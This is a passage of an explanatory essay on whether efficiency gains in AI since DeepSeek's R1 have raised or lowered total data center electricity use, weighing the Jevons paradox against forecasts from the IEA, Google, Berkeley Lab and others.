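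Nadella's prediction that use would "skyrocket" had prominent support. The economist Nouriel Roubini told Axios that the "positive supply shock" would massively increase demand for AI computing, and Morgan Stanley's energy analysts saw several signs that the paradox applied. Mark Mills made the historical case in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, was far more fuel-efficient than earlier airliners and carried more than three times as many passengers. Airlines went on to fly more planes and burn more fuel. Mills argued that computing followed the same course, because at 1980 efficiency a smartphone would use as much electricity as a football stadium and nobody would have had one.

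That last point is the best reason to distrust low estimates of elasticity, because a study of today's customers can't count uses that will exist only when AI is much cheaper. But Mills's examples cover decades in which populations and incomes also grew, and jets were faster as well as more efficient, so they don't show how much of the extra fuel use came from efficiency. Energy use also rose in every case he cites. In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) consider a rebound in AI highly plausible. But they also note that forecasters during the dot-com boom wrongly projected a surge in computing's energy use, partly because they overlooked gains in data center efficiency. They don't assume that AI will follow either pattern.

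Jigar Shah, a clean energy investor who had run the US Energy Department's loan office, said in a Latitude Media podcast recorded on 5 February that about 25,000 MW of new load was "credibly signing contracts" for delivery by 2030. Running continuously, that load would use 219 TWh a year, more than all US data centers used in 2023. He also said that most of the growth at that point came from ordinary cloud computing, which a more efficient language model would hardly affect. If he was right, electricity use would still rise a lot, whatever the elasticity of demand for AI.

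Shah gave no source for the 25,000 MW, and a contract reserves capacity without guaranteeing that anyone will use it. The podcast's host mentioned a proposal by American Electric Power in Ohio to charge data centers for at least 85% of their predicted demand even if they used less. Such a rule protects other customers from some of the cost of overestimating demand, but the electricity may still go unused. Katherine Hamilton, another of the hosts, warned against overbuilding the way the power company Calpine had in 2017. Signed contracts were also little help in predicting the number of future deals, which was what had worried Jefferies.

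*Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025), an article by economists at the University of Chicago's Kent Clark Center, called the idea that demand would soar enough to outweigh the efficiency gains "at best, questionable", because not every good is like coal in the mid-nineteenth century. There are good reasons to think AI might differ. A hospital or law firm may hold back because it doesn't trust the answers or hasn't fitted AI into its work, and a lower price solves neither problem. However, the article offered no estimate of its own, and these obstacles could shrink as the models improve. It also described a problem for the technology companies that had welcomed the paradox. Their valuations assumed large profits from AI, and DeepSeek suggested a much more competitive market. If AI becomes what Nadella called a "commodity we just can't get enough of", electricity companies could benefit even as competition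 reduces the profits of companies that sell AI.

### Growth below the forecast

Electricity use can rise strongly and still fall short of a forecast, but much of this debate considered only a collapse in demand or the Jevons paradox. On the day of the sell-off, Morningstar analyst Travis Miller wrote in a note quoted by E&E News that data centers would increase electricity demand, "but not as much as market valuations suggested".

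Suppose a forecaster expects AI use to grow eightfold by 2030 and electricity per use to halve, so that AI's total electricity use quadruples. Then an unexpected discovery halves electricity per use again, and the price falls in proportion. If the elasticity is 0.5, AI use grows to about 11 times its starting level and total electricity use to 2.8 times. The paradox has not occurred, because total electricity use is 29% below the forecast, even though it is well above its starting level. If the elasticity is 1.5, total electricity use grows to 5.7 times its starting level, well above the forecast.

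*The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data and artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that over one past period, data centers' workload rose by 340% while their energy use, excluding cryptocurrency, rose by 20 to 70%. This would be an example of the Jevons paradox only if efficiency gains caused most of the additional work, and a good deal of it would presumably have come anyway as more people went online. Testing for the paradox means comparing energy use with what it would have been without the efficiency gains, which nobody can observe directly.

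In the middle outcome, grid operators would still need new power plants and transmission lines, though fewer than planned or somewhat later. Investors who bought shares at prices that assumed the full forecast would lose money. A fall in Vistra's share price could therefore be justified even while demand for its electricity was rising.

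## What has happened to AI efficiency and electricity use since January 2025?

A simple AI answer now uses far less electricity than it did in early 2025, but data centers use more in total. Their worldwide consumption rose by about 17% in 2025. Freed was referring to this pattern when he said the paradox was holding, although other causes could also produce it.

### Electricity per answer

In 2025, Google estimated that the median text prompt in its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours. The estimate covered the AI chips, the rest of the server, machines kept idle in reserve, and cooling. Google reported that the figure fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, which implies that it started at about 8 watt-hours. Some prompts may have used far more than the median.

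Other estimates of the energy used by simple queries are similar. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* gives a median of 0.31 watt-hours per query for a leading model running on a large, well-managed service, but more than ten times as much for long reasoning and for agents. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Tokens have become much cheaper, but an agent can use thousands of times as many as a chatbot.

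The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather measured this in his own work, in a post republished as Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. Over eight weeks in mid-2026, he typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. These prompts triggered more than 14,000 calls to the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. Only 0.4% of those tokens were text the model generated. About 96% came from the agent rereading its earlier work at each step, which takes much less computation per token than reading something new.

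Hausfather knew his exact token counts, but Anthropic doesn't publish the electricity used per token, so he applied three outside methods. His central estimate was 170 kilowatt-hours, with a range of 70 to 330. That is about 150 watt-hours per prompt, which is about 600 times what the median chat prompt uses and about 19 times what the median Gemini prompt used before the 33-fold improvement. His average isn't typical, because he is a heavy user who sometimes runs several agents at once on large data sets.

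Google's total electricity use rose while its figure per prompt fell. Its data centers used 42 TWh in 2025, 38.4% more than in 2024, according to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026). Brandt's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (2026) reports that the whole company's use rose 37%, the largest increase in Google's history. The previous year's increase was 27%, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026).

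The data centers used an extra 11.8 TWh of electricity, according to New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* (2026). At 0.24 watt-hours each, that is enough for 49 trillion text prompts, or about 16 a day for every person on Earth. Ordinary text prompts therefore can't explain much of the growth. The rest must have gone to heavier AI tasks, training, cloud customers and older services such as search and video, but outsiders can't tell how much went to each without a breakdown.

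### Consumption, capacity and plans

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the most widely used global estimates of data center electricity use. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), the IEA estimates that data centers consumed 485 TWh in 2025, about 70 TWh (17%) more than in 2024. Consumption at sites built mainly for AI grew by 50%. The International Data Center Authority, a think tank, also estimated 17% growth for data centers overall, as Storrow reports in *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%* (2026).

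Even these consumption figures are partly inferred. The IEA's analysts had to work out the electricity use of Amazon's data centers from the company's water figures.

US electricity demand rose by 2% in 2025, and data centers accounted for around half of the increase, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. The data centers' share was roughly 40 TWh. The agency expected total US demand to grow by close to 2% again in 2026, led by data centers, air conditioning and industry (IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026)).

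The most detailed recent study of individual buildings was published in Nature Sustainability in November 2026. Its preprint, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), identified 403 large US data centers and checked their locations and footprints against satellite images. The average site could draw 39.9 MW. If sites drew 58% of their maximum on average, as the preprint assumes, they would use 82 TWh a year, or about 1.8% of US electricity. The total would be 68 TWh at 48% and 99 TWh at 70%.

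The study covers May 2024 to April 2025, mostly before DeepSeek released R1. It is useful as a baseline, but it can't show how the industry responded. It also leaves out smaller data centers and some large ones. Guidi and colleagues estimated that their sample covered 56 to 82% of the electricity used by US hyperscale sites.

Data centers' share of electricity use is far higher in some states than the national 2%. The climate news site Grist compared the study's estimates with each state's electricity sales in 2024, in an article republished by Fortune as *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026). The study's 403 sites used the equivalent of 18.6% of sales in Oregon, 15.5% in Virginia and 13.1% in Iowa. A separate analysis for Oregon, which counted more data centers, put their share at about 23% in 2025, up from 3% in 2015. It associated them with 96% of the growth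 in the state's electricity sales since 2020. The utility Dominion Energy estimated that data centers bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold in 2025. No federal agency tracks these shares, because surveys of utilities put data centers in broad categories such as "commercial".

Capacity figures look much larger. US grid power supplied to data centers, including cryptocurrency mines, grew by 25% in 2025 to 64.4 GW, according to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026). If these data centers had drawn that much all year, they would have used 564 TWh, more than the IEA's estimate for data centers worldwide. The 64.4 GW must therefore be closer to the most they could draw than to their average draw.

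Computing capacity can grow faster than electricity use because newer chips do more work per watt. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. In November it estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. Electricity use at AI-focused sites grew 1.5 times in 2025. The periods differ and chips can sit idle, but the gap gives some idea of how much more electricity operators would have used if they had added the same computing power with older chips.

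Announced projects are the least reliable guide. *Mapped* (Sergent, 2026) used records from the market intelligence company Cleanview, which listed 13.2 GW of operating capacity in August 2026. The 250 data centers planned for future years would raise that more than sevenfold. However, Cleanview's complete list included 45 canceled projects and about 450 with no completion date. Its operating total is also only a fifth of S&P Global's, so comparing one company's planned capacity with the other's operating capacity would give a meaningless growth rate.

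### The forecasts after the sell-off

The IEA's main projection for data center electricity use in 2030 hardly changed. It was just over 945 TWh in April 2025, as PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* reported, and 950 TWh a year later. The agency's projections for AI-focused sites were also similar. In 2025 it expected their electricity use to more than quadruple by 2030, and in 2026 it expected their use to triple from a level that had already grown by half, which comes to 4.5 times the 2024 level.

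This stability is less informative about DeepSeek than it looks, because the 2025 projection came out three months after the sell-off and may have taken R1 into account. It does show that another year of rapid efficiency gains, with energy per task falling at least tenfold by the IEA's estimate, did not lead the agency to lower its total. (The agency published a new World Energy Outlook in November 2026, so 950 TWh may no longer be its latest figure.)

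Shipments of AI servers were a key input to the 2025 projection. If companies keep buying every server that manufacturers can make, better algorithms won't change a forecast based on shipments. In 2026, the IEA's analysts judged that shortages of chips, equipment and grid connections had made very fast growth before 2030 less likely, but that growth after 2030 might be higher than expected.

E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* reported that researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory were expected to update their 2024 outlook, and that many other forecasts had risen over the previous year. The 2024 outlook projected that US data centers would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028. Guidi and colleagues cite an IEA estimate of about 200 TWh for 2024, and growth of 40 TWh would bring that to 240 TWh in 2025. Use would reach 360 TWh in 2028 if it kept growing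 by 40 TWh a year, or about 415 TWh if it kept growing by a fifth each year. Both results are in the lower half of Berkeley's range, so growth so far supports the forecast but not its upper end.

The US Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, expects slower growth. It projected that servers would use 446 to 818 TWh in 2050, according to OK Energy Today's *Data center electricity use on the rise* (2026). These figures exclude cooling, but the low end is still below the most that Berkeley's researchers thought possible for 2028.

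PJM's forecasts are harder to compare over time because a lower total in a later forecast might reflect PJM's stricter screening of requests rather than weaker demand. S&P Global's analysts found that the power supplied to US data centers in 2025 exceeded their own June 2025 figure.

### Did efficiency cause the growth?

Hausfather thinks the growth in data centers' electricity use is an example of the Jevons paradox, which would mean they would be using less electricity today if AI had stayed less efficient. AI chips have become about 150 times more efficient since 2016, and he argues that if improvements this large were going to lower AI's total consumption, they would have done so already.

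That doesn't follow, because demand could have grown for other reasons, and efficiency could have kept electricity use lower than it would otherwise have been. Hausfather, for example, estimates that his eight weeks of work would have taken 950 kilowatt-hours on hardware from 2020, instead of 170. If he would have done all the same work anyway, better chips saved 780 kilowatt-hours. They raised his electricity use only if he would have done less than about 18% of the work with the old chips. He might well have done less than that, since the old chips would have made the work slower and more expensive, but nobody can tell from his logs.

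The most direct test is to see how use changes when a model's price falls but its quality stays the same. The OpenRouter studies tried to do this, and their estimates don't support an elasticity above 1 for the whole market, at least in the short run.

Better models are a rival explanation. If people mainly want more capable AI, they should keep choosing the newest models even when a cheap one can match last year's best, and they should be willing to spend more. The IEA reports that major providers had three times as many active users as a year earlier and five times as much revenue, so revenue per user rose by about two-thirds. This fits demand for better models, but it also fits the paradox, since an elasticity above 1 would raise spending too. Separating the two explanations would require figures for use by model, which Meyer asked Freed about.

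Electricity use at AI-focused sites grew by half while the number of users tripled, so electricity per user fell by about half. If the energy for a given task fell tenfold, each user must have been getting about five times as much work out of the models. This calculation is rough because those sites also train models and the user figures come from a few companies. But it suggests that people were using AI more heavily, as would be expected if they were adopting agents.

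Agents needed both better models and lower costs. A programmer won't leave an agent running for an hour if it usually fails, however cheap it is, and few people would pay for millions of tokens per prompt at 2023 prices. If either improvement alone would have produced little growth, there is no single correct way to say how much of the growth each one caused.

Electricity use can also rise because companies build data centers before customers need them. That would likely leave chips underused and lead to a sharp slowdown when investors lost patience. There are some signs of this. The IEA found that leading companies planned to raise capital spending by 75% in 2026, which would absorb almost all the cash from their operations. The market value of the largest data center companies rose by about $2 trillion between March and October 2025 and then stagnated, which the agency attributed largely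 to worry about this spending. In January 2025 investors had been frightened by AI's efficiency gains, but a year later they were more concerned about whether AI would earn enough to pay for the buildout.

Fivefold revenue growth makes it unlikely that the data centers are sitting unused, but it doesn't show that revenue will cover their cost. Figures on how heavily the chips are used would help, but operators publish little about individual sites.

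Most of the large data centers that opened in 2025 must have been planned before DeepSeek's R1 existed, because transformers take two to three years to arrive and a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. Operators could use existing chips more in response to cheaper AI, but they could not have designed, built and connected many new sites within the year. Most of the growth in 2025 therefore can't have been a response to DeepSeek, although it could have been a response to earlier efficiency gains. Any effect of R1 on construction would appear later, mixed with the effects of every model released since.

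### When chips and power run short

Shortages make the paradox harder to detect. If a data center is running at full power and still has customers waiting, doubling the efficiency of its models lets it answer twice as many questions with the same electricity. The expected saving disappears, so an observer would measure a rebound effect of 100%. Yet the data center would have used the same power without the improvement, and total electricity use will rise only when the operator can open another site.

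As long as customers are waiting, an elasticity of 0.7 and one of 1.5 can therefore lead to the same electricity use. Once supply catches up, the results differ. At 0.7, a large efficiency gain would clear the queue and leave chips idle, and companies would build less. At 1.5, cheaper answers would attract enough new work to justify building more.

The industry has been short of several things at once. Analysts cited by the IEA estimated that factories could make enough high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027, which is close to the growth in the agency's main projection. Memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, which would have offset some of the savings from better algorithms before they reached customers. Companies may also have ordered more equipment than they needed for fear of missing out, so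 full order books may overstate demand.

Jonathan Koomey, Meyer's guest in 2024, remains cautious. In *Understanding AI Energy Use*, he and Masanet argue that many recent assessments of AI's effects lack rigor and that all of these effects are subject to "deep uncertainty". The most useful evidence on the paradox may come when memory and grid connections are no longer scarce. If efficiency keeps improving then and companies still want more power, the case for a large rebound will be stronger, though better models could still explain some of the demand.
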